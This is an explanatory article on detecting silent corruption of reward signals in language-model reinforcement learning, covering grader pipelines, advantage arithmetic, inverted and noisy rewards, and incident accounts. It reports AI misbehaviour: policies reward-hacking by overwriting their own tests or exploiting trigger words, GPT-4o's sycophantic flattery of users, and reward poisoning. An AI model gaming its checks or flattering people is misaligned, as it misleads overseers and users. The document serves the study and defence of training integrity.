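# Detecting Silent Corruption of Reward Signals During a Training Run

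## How a training run produces and uses rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and the training code changes the program so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The reward may come from a model of human preferences, a second language model applying a list of criteria, or a test suite.

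Rewards are the only information the training code has about what the developers want. If the rewards are wrong, the run trains the model toward the wrong behaviour, and it can continue to do so without an error message or an odd-looking graph. The corruption is silent when the existing monitoring does not flag it. Whether statistical monitoring tools such as control charts can catch it during the run depends first on which numbers the run produces and how it uses them.

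The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one response or task attempt that the policy produces during training and that receives a reward. A grader is any component that scores a rollout.

### From prompt to score

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. In the main stage of training the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used 256 prompts per step and the policy wrote 16 responses to each, for a total of 4,096 rollouts per weight update. NVIDIA doubled the batch to 8,192 rollouts for the successor models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

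Rollouts range from a page of mathematics to long pieces of work. In the software-engineering stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, each rollout opens an isolated container with a code repository. The policy issues commands and edits files until it has a patch, and the system then runs the tests that a correct patch must pass. The reward is binary. This sort of grader, called a verifier, is the simplest. *ReSyn* (2026) defines the reward as r = V(a), where V is the verifier, a is the answer, and r is 1 if the verifier marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

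Generation, scoring and training usually happen in different programs. NVIDIA runs generation and training on separate processors and sends new weights to the generating machines as soon as they are available, so one rollout can contain text from two versions of the policy. Separate servers compute the rewards and return them through a programming interface before they are used in training.

### Rewards from human preferences

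For many tasks, such as summarization, nobody can write a program that decides whether the output is good. In these cases, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect human judgements, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human preferences. They showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. The judgements were noisy. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

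Later work mostly asks for a choice between two responses. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the response that the labeller chose, y_r for the one that the labeller rejected, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

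Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over all labelled pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 100 to every score would leave the fit just as good. Developers have to set the scale by hand, and a mean reward of 2.1 on a graph is meaningless without knowing how they did so. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces an OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) shifted the scores so that the human-written reference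 summaries averaged zero.

Even a sound reward model makes many mistakes. Huang and colleagues trained reward models that picked the summary people preferred in 63% of held-out comparisons at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. Some of these errors probably reflect disagreement among the labellers, and the held-out set also contained kinds of comparison that the training set lacked.

In their pipeline, the reward model outputs a number at every token (a word or fragment of a word), but training makes only the number at the end-of-response token meaningful. The numbers at earlier positions are almost always negative. Code that read the score one position too early would get one of these meaningless numbers without crashing. If a response never reaches its end token, the code substitutes a fixed reward of −1.

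### Many graders in one run

Current pipelines rarely depend on one source of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. A language model used as a judge falls between the two. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for instance, a fixed judge model reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer, then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Another approach uses a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. A judge assesses each criterion and the code combines the results into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

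*Nemotron 3 Super* combined 21 task environments and 37 datasets in one training stage, covering mathematics, code, safety, chat, puzzles and tool use. NVIDIA found that training on all of them together gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions in others. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the system sends each rollout to the verifier or reward model for its environment, so the rewards in one batch come from both test results and learned preferences. For its chat specialist, NVIDIA used a generative reward model (one that writes an assessment before it scores) to compare every response with a fixed response from another company's model, and averaged the scores over the rubric.

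In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For everything else, it replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, with the policy itself acting as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust. However, the grader changes whenever the policy does, so there is no fixed grader to compare against.

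A single rollout can also receive several reward terms, which ordinary code combines, usually as a weighted sum. The rules can be more complicated. For a video-reasoning model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a correct answer keeps its full reward if its reasoning is at most 1,024 tokens long. For longer reasoning, the reward is multiplied by a factor that falls linearly from 1.0 at 1,024 tokens to 0.95 at 4,096 and then stays at 0.95, so a correct answer with 2,560 tokens of reasoning earns 0.975. If the response does not have exactly one well-formed block of reasoning, the code sets the task reward to zero and also replaces the advantage, which is computed later, with −5.

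### The KL penalty

A reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. To keep the policy near that territory, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, ρ(y|x) is the probability under a reference model (normally the policy before reinforcement learning), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. With β = 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues used, a response that is 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.23 points.

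The penalty slows the policy's drift but is not guaranteed to prevent it. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model's scores rose by more than the penalty, even though the summaries had degenerated into words run together without spaces. An outside judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them to the human-written references less than 20% of the time.

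Some versions of the penalty adjust automatically. In part of their work, Ziegler and colleagues varied β during the run to steer the KL divergence toward a chosen target. A steady KL curve then reflects this adjustment as much as the health of the run. Many recent runs have no penalty at all. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool, lists zero as the default β, on the grounds that several studies found the term unnecessary and that leaving it out has become common practice.

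### From rewards to an update

The training code still has to decide which rollouts to reinforce. A reward of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Older pipelines, including those of Ziegler and of Huang, use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which an additional model estimates the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in the NVIDIA and DeepSeek work above, compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. The result is the advantage:

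A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. (Code that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gets 0.58, and advantages of ±0.87.) The update then makes every token of the first and fourth rollouts more likely and every token of the second and third less likely, in proportion to the advantage. When the code reuses one batch for several updates, it also clips the change so that no token's probability moves too far at once.

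Suppose the grader wrongly fails the fourth rollout. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are now +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. This one error changes all four advantages. The update now pushes against the correct fourth answer, harder toward the first rollout, and less hard against the two that really failed.

Some errors cancel when advantages are computed. Adding five points to all four rewards, or doubling them, makes the graph of mean reward jump but leaves the advantages unchanged. Inversion, in which better outputs receive lower reward, can change the sign of every advantage without changing the mean or standard deviation of the rewards. Flipping the original group to 0, 1, 1, 0, for example, leaves both at 0.5.

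If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from reward, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation for a tool that applies the method to image-type generators, treats a persistently high share of such groups as a sign that the reward has saturated or the tasks are too easy or too hard. Not every implementation divides by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face's tool can use the whole batch's standard deviation instead, or it can skip the division, in which case the raw size of the rewards affects the size of the update.

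### What a run logs

Training software writes a set of summary numbers at each step, or every few steps, and these are what an engineer normally watches.

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | The average reward over the batch, after the code has combined the terms |
| Reward standard deviation | How much the rewards in the batch differ from one another |
| Share of zero-spread groups | The fraction of the batch in groups whose rollouts all received the same reward |
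| KL divergence | How far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's |
| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens |
| Response length | The average number of tokens in a rollout |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the weight change that the batch calls for, before the optimiser scales it |

*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy run on an arithmetic-style task in which reward rose steadily, KL divergence stayed bounded, entropy fell gradually and response length stayed fairly stable. Almost all of these signals are expected to change during training, which makes an alarm harder to set than on a factory line.

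Some runs don't log every quantity in the table. Hugging Face's tool logs KL divergence only if β is above zero, so that row is missing under the default settings. The loss, which the optimiser minimises, is a poor substitute. In a forum post titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user describes a log in which the loss was zero but the reward and the gradient norm were not. This is probably because, on fresh rollouts with each response weighted equally, the reward part of the loss is just the average advantage, and the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Mean reward is less informative in a run with many environments because it averages test results with judges' scores, but Hugging Face's tool also logs a separate mean and standard deviation for each reward function.

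### Where a fault can enter

Following the reward from its origin to the graph gives seven places where something can go wrong.

1. Preference labels. Labellers disagree, so some error is always present. A data-processing mistake that swaps the chosen and rejected responses reverses what the reward model learns. Someone with access can also falsify labels on purpose, which is one form of poisoning.
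2. Reward-model weights. A run can load the wrong checkpoint. Some runs also replace the reward model as they go: with fresh labels arriving during training, Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times after the first fit.
3. Grader prompt or version. An edit to a rubric, or a new release of the judge model, changes the score that the same response receives. A grader that keeps learning, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, can produce drift, a gradual change in how the rewards relate to what the developers intended.
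4. Grader input. The grader may receive a truncated response, the wrong reference answer or an answer in a format that it cannot parse. NVIDIA audited the reference answers for its visual-reasoning tasks for compatibility with the reward functions.
5. Reward-combination code, together with the connections that carry scores to it. A wrong sign or weight here affects every rollout that passes through. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, list real faults in transport that raised no error, from reinforcement learning outside language models. One version of the Tianshou library dropped the rewards that an agent earned while its opponent moved, and the RLlib library gave some agents a reward of 0 in place of the environment's.
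6. Advantage computation and the update that follows it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, describes a one-line bug in Hugging Face's GRPO code that used an average over the whole response where the calculation called for a separate value at each token. The rewards were correct and the gradients were wrong. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and the bug surfaced only when a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's published specification.
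7. Logging. In version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, Gou and Lu found that under one setting the episode statistics left out the first reward of every episode after an environment's first. The trainer received the right rewards and the log showed the wrong totals.

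## What counts as silent corruption of a reward

The intended reward is the score the designers meant a rollout to receive, and the delivered reward is the score that reaches the training update. The reward is corrupted when the two differ. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) models this corruption as a noisy channel that takes in a true reward r* and outputs a reward r̃, which may differ from r*. The training code receives only r̃.

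Someone still has to decide what r* is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. A score of 1 is right if the designers meant to reward correct answers, but an error if they meant to reward valid reasoning.

It makes more sense to count errors as corruption only when they go beyond those the designers accepted, either because there are more of them or because they follow a different pattern. Designers who measure an error rate and go ahead anyway have accepted that rate. Taken literally, the definition would count accepted errors too, making almost every run corrupt, since even the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained disagreed with people on about a third of comparisons.

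Whether corruption is silent depends on the monitoring as much as on the fault. Suppose a run draws equally on 21 task environments, and a sign error in one of them turns a 70% pass rate into 30%. The overall mean reward falls by about 0.02, which nobody will notice on a graph, so the error is silent if the run logs only that mean. Logging each environment separately would show a drop of 0.4, and the error would then be silent only if no alarm covered that graph and nobody looked at it.

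### Kinds of corruption

A full inversion reverses the reward for every rollout. A stray minus sign can cause this. So can using a test program's exit code directly as the reward, because by Unix convention 0 means success, and failures therefore get a higher reward than successes. A partial inversion affects only some rollouts, such as those in one environment or a random fraction of the total.

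One cause of drift, the gradual kind of corruption, is a change in the grader, so that the same response gets a different score than it did last week. This can happen without a new model. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, two configurations of one maths-checking library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically equal to the reference. Engineers can find this drift by rescoring some stored responses.

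The other cause is a change in the policy's outputs while the grader stays the same. Scoring stored responses again won't detect this, because their scores haven't changed. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for English summaries on material translated into French, Spanish and German. It picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and 65.7% when only the responses were translated. The larger drop is a concern for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses and leaves the prompts alone, although translation only roughly approximates what happens in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, but that measurement also comes from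 outside reinforcement learning.

Poisoning is deliberate corruption by someone with access to the preference data, feedback or reward. The term refers to the cause, so a poisoned reward can look like any of the other kinds of corruption, and a small, targeted attack may be barely noticeable.

Grader input is corrupted when a working grader receives the wrong material. The obvious cases are truncated responses and mismatched reference answers, but the input can also include too much. For example, if a judge should assess only the final answer, a change in formatting code could also send it the policy's reasoning, including repeated claims that the answer is verified. The judge may then give higher scores for confidence, even though it would still pass every test on properly formatted input.

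### Hacking, bad targets and hardware

In reward hacking, the policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing the task. This also opens a gap between delivered and intended reward, so it overlaps with silent corruption. But an exploitable flaw may have no effect until the policy finds it, whereas an inverted reward is wrong from the first affected step, whatever the policy does. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing a trigger word. With "python" as the word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. With "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

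A badly chosen reward is not corrupted if it reaches the update as intended. If the designers reward brevity and get curt, useless answers, a monitor that compares delivered with intended reward should not raise an alert. A better grader doesn't fix a badly chosen reward either. In one study in the survey, a strong judge applied a medical rubric during training, and judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

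A defective processor sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This counts as reward corruption if the processor is running the reward model, because the delivered reward is then wrong, but not if it is computing the policy's weight update from a correct reward. Neither the averaging bug in Hugging Face's GRPO code nor the logging bug in Gymnasium counts, because the correct reward reached the trainer in each case.

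Some cases are harder to place:

- A "not" slips into a rubric. The judge applies the text exactly as written, but the designers meant the opposite, so this is inversion. Gupta and Joshi report that negated rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9 in one study, while incomplete rubrics did much milder damage. An incomplete rubric is a bad choice if its designers never thought of the missing criteria, and corruption if an edit deleted them.
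- The policy overwrites its own tests. In one experiment in the survey, a small model ended up doing this in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems. It is reward hacking by cause, and the rewards that follow are as corrupt as if an engineer had broken the tests.
- A checker rejects correct answers in English, and the policy switches to Chinese. This happened too. The Chinese answers earn the reward they should, so a graph of mean reward would show a recovery, but the checker is still broken.
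- The policy's most common answer to each question serves as the answer key. In one such run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the mean reward kept rising. If the designers meant to reward correct answers, this is drift, even though the code did what they wrote.

The fault benchmark by Zhang and colleagues sorts reward faults mostly by how they look. A reward spike inflates the values, and a reward collapse brings them close to zero. The benchmark's 16 fault types do not include inversion, which is a significant omission because the size of a change on the reward graph is a poor guide to the harm done.

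### Offsets, rescaling and sign flips

The earlier example, in which four rewards were doubled or raised by five points, is a case of a general rule. Suppose a fault replaces every reward r in a group with a + b·r. The group mean becomes a + b·mean and the standard deviation becomes |b| times its old value. The new advantage is therefore

(a + b·r_i − a − b·mean) / (|b| · standard deviation) = (b / |b|) · A_i

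The offset a and the size of b have disappeared. Only the sign of b is left, and a negative b reverses the training.

This holds only if a and b are the same across the whole group. For example, Huang and colleagues gave unfinished responses a fixed reward of −1. If a fault subtracted 5 from the reward model's scores, which centre on roughly zero, but didn't change that fixed reward, an unfinished response would become one of the highest-scoring in the batch. Doubling one term in a weighted sum has a similar effect, because it changes how much the policy gains by trading one goal against another.

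The algorithm also matters, because the size of b cancels only if the code divides by the standard deviation. Even then, most code adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so shrinking the rewards far enough weakens the update. In PPO, an offset disturbs the updates until the model that predicts the expected reward has adjusted to it.

### A pass/fail grader that flips

A fault might swap the rewards of a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the policy passes a fraction q of the time, the swap changes the mean reward from q to 1 − q but leaves the variance at q(1 − q).

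At a 50% pass rate, the flip leaves the mean reward at 0.5 and the variance at 0.25. The share of groups with no spread doesn't change either, since a group scored as all passes is now scored as all fails, and vice versa. The mean then starts to rise because the policy is learning to fail.

At a 70% pass rate, the flip is visible at first:

| Moment | True pass rate | Mean delivered reward | Variance |
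|---|---|---|---|
| Last step before the flip | 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| First step after it | 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Later | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Later still | 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Near the end | 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |

A simple alarm would catch the large drop from 0.70 to 0.30. But an engineer who misses it, or blames it on a harder batch of problems, then sees the reward recover steadily to a new high. If the fault is present from the first step, there is no drop. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for how the share of bad outputs changes under GRPO. In its simplified model, an inverted run that starts at a 70% pass rate has exactly the same mean-reward curve as a healthy run that starts at 30%, so no analysis of that curve could tell the two runs apart.

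All this assumes that the log records the reward after the fault. A sign error could easily occur in the code that combines the reward terms (a sign error did reach one of Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 runs). In that case, a graph of the score as it leaves the grader would show the true pass rate falling toward zero, while a graph of the combined reward would climb. Logging both would expose the fault immediately. If the grader itself has swapped pass and fail, the logged reward climbs wherever it is recorded, and only an independent measure of quality can reveal the fault.

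### Flipping only some of the rewards

Now let the fault flip each pass/fail reward at random with probability p. A good output receives 1 with probability 1 − p, and a bad output receives 1 with probability p. The difference between their expected rewards is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Suppose a fault flips a 0/1 reward with probability p. The policy learns from the difference in expected reward between good and bad outputs, which is 1 without the fault and 1 − 2p with it. At p = 0.08, 84% of that difference remains. At p = 0.5 none remains, and at p = 1 the difference is −1, which is full inversion. If the grader instead wrongly passes bad outputs at rate ρ⁺ and wrongly fails good ones at rate ρ⁻, the difference is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index, J.

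Rad and colleagues show that after normalisation, the gap in expected advantage between good and bad outputs is J/σ, where J is the gap in expected reward and σ is the standard deviation of the delivered rewards. At a true pass rate of 50%, flipping 8% of the rewards leaves σ at 0.5, so the advantage gap falls to 84% of its clean value, as J does. At 90%, the same flip rate raises σ from 0.30 to 0.37 and the advantage gap falls to 68%, so the fault does more damage as the policy improves. The mean reward barely changes, falling from 0.70 to 0.668 at a 70% pass rate.

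It is less clear how much this affects final accuracy. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training with any positive J reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, but more slowly, while a negative J leads to collapse. They found the same reversal at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose analysis includes a KL penalty, prove that noise also lowers final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi think the two results are compatible, because accuracy recovers fully only without the penalty, and real runs stop after a fixed budget anyway.

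The effect of flipped rewards varies a great deal between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped and still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

The formula also assumes that the policy can't tell which rewards the fault will flip. Suppose the 8% are all the rewards for one kind of task, such as questions about medicine. The average difference is still 0.84 overall, but it is −1 for medical questions. The policy can recognise these questions, so it would probably get worse at medicine while getting better at everything else. This wouldn't show up in a single number for the severity of a partial inversion, or in an average over all tasks.

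### When a useless reward still raises scores

Testing the policy can miss a broken reward, though it is the natural fallback when the reward graph can't be trusted. In 2025, some of the most popular models in the field turned out to improve at the task even when trained on a broken reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO and a series of increasingly bad rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

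| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

The coin toss carries no information about the answer, yet it gave nearly three quarters of the full gain. The odds of the toss hardly mattered, since rewarding 70% of responses and rewarding one in a thousand both worked in the end. The wrong-answer scheme rewarded only one particular wrong answer per question, so it is not an inversion of the correct reward. Shao and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were close to the truth and that the reward therefore still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

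The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally gained little from these spurious rewards or got worse. The effect also varied by test. When Qwen was trained with rewards other than the one for correct answers, its score changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data ended.

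Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve accuracy. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Random advantages average out to zero, but clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, which they think strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen had a helpful habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is far too weak to explain the gains, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often improved without it. They argue instead that random rewards harm stronger models less. In one run without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model that had learned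 from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable at around step 150.

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards did not reliably improve it. When they inverted the reward, replacing it with one minus its correct value, performance quickly collapsed. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the model.

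The starting scores are also questionable. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it already had without the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise a series of reinforcement learning papers, beginning with *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting starting accuracies that don't match official or standardised evaluations.

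Memorisation can't fully explain gains from random rewards, however, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports them on synthetic arithmetic problems. The study used two versions of OLMo, one saved at the end of general pre-training and one saved slightly later, after some training on more selective, task-focused text. Both then trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. In one set of 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so luck plays a large part.

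If the grader for a Qwen2.5-Math-7B run had broken and started returning random rewards, the model's MATH-500 score could still have risen by 20 points, and most people would have called the run a success. A capability test is better at detecting a fully inverted reward, at least on problems the model hasn't seen. It is weak evidence against random or partly wrong rewards unless the engineers know how much the same model would have gained from a useless reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring that gain with comparison runs that use random rewards and format rewards, and testing on benchmarks newer than the model. They also recommend recording a trusted grader's score beside the training reward, which checks the reward itself and not just the resulting policy.

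## Training runs that went wrong unnoticed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of training runs that continued while the reward was faulty. They explain each fault and usually say who spotted it, but they give little detail about what the graphs looked like at the time. Readers have to work out some of that from how the reward was calculated.

### A sign error overnight

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. A code refactor (a reorganisation meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged) introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Their instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its tone was positive. The reward model therefore gave such text very low scores, which the bug turned into the highest rewards. The policy quickly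 learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage was.

The text was fluent, which is odd because a flipped reward would normally produce gibberish. The policy trains on the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, r − β log(π/ρ). If a bug reverses the sign of that whole quantity, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the policy is rewarded for writing text that the reference model considers unlikely. This bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled for that term and only the score was reversed. The paper's explanation is very short, but this reading fits the result.

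| Training signal | What the policy gains from | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| r − β log(π/ρ) | High scores and natural text | Happy, fluent continuations |
| −r + β log(π/ρ) | Low scores and unnatural text | Incoherent text |
| −r − β log(π/ρ) | Low scores and natural text | Fluent text of the worst-rated kind |

With the correct signal, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β), the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. The double flip changes that factor to e^(−r/β). If β = 0.5 and the reference model gives two continuations equal probability, one that scores two points below the other should end up about 55 times less likely, but the double flip makes it about 55 times more likely.

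Ziegler and colleagues don't describe that night's graphs, but most of them probably looked ordinary. The penalty was working, so the KL divergence should not have grown unusually large. Every continuation was 24 tokens long, so response length couldn't change. The mean reward would have fallen well below zero if the code logged the raw score, and climbed as in a successful run if it logged the flipped one.

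Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only once it had finished. They propose a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that any labeller could halt a run. This suits runs in which labellers rate the policy's outputs as it trains, because they would see the explicit text long before the researchers woke up. But the same paper recommends collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. Labellers then don't see the new outputs until the round is over, so they wouldn't know to halt it.

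Fresh labels wouldn't have repaired the run either, because the labellers' judgements were right and the code then reversed them. This is the clearest published case of silent corruption in the strict sense, in which ordinary code fully inverted the reward.

### Labellers who rewarded copying

The same project had a second failure, which lasted much longer. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels. The resulting policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

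The fine-tuned model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues found worrying. Copying the first three sentences of the source beat the human summaries about as often (97% on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles). The researchers suspect that many labellers were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, because that is a fast way to confirm that it is accurate. Copying did help with accuracy, since the researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the fine-tuned model were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the original model.

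The final comparisons couldn't expose the problem because they came from the same pool of labellers as the training data. The labelling company, Scale AI, checked quality by mixing questions with agreed answers into the labellers' work. But the outputs in those questions came from the original model, so they became distinguishable from the live ones as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues report that drops in label quality often went undetected until a run was complete, or well after.

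In an earlier version, labellers rated outputs from 1 to 10. Their ratings tended to drift during training as they got used to the changing policy's outputs, so an 8 late in the run didn't mean the same thing as an 8 at the start.

The copying problem was partly a badly chosen reward, because the instructions included a penalty for inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. It was also partly corruption. Labellers were supposed to judge whether a summary was useful and good, and those who checked only for copying didn't do that, so their labels differed from what the designers meant to collect.

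### User approval in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an early OpenAI statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish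 the reward weights or an experiment isolating each change's effect.

Each change had looked beneficial in its own tests, which can happen even when the combination is harmful. Suppose the original mix of rewards scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 toward flattery. The candid answer still scores 0.25 higher after any single change, but the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher after all three. In a method such as GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, a lead of 0.05 between two responses produces as strong a policy update as a lead of 0.4 would.

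OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a trial in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one) seemed to like it. But these A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the new reward came from the same kind of rating, so a model trained on it would naturally do well in them. Asking the GPT-2 labellers to assess a model trained on their own labels would have much the same weakness.

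Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear. They changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that night, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

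The reward was badly chosen, not corrupted. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the ratings reached the training update as its engineers intended, with the weight they had chosen.

### Creature words

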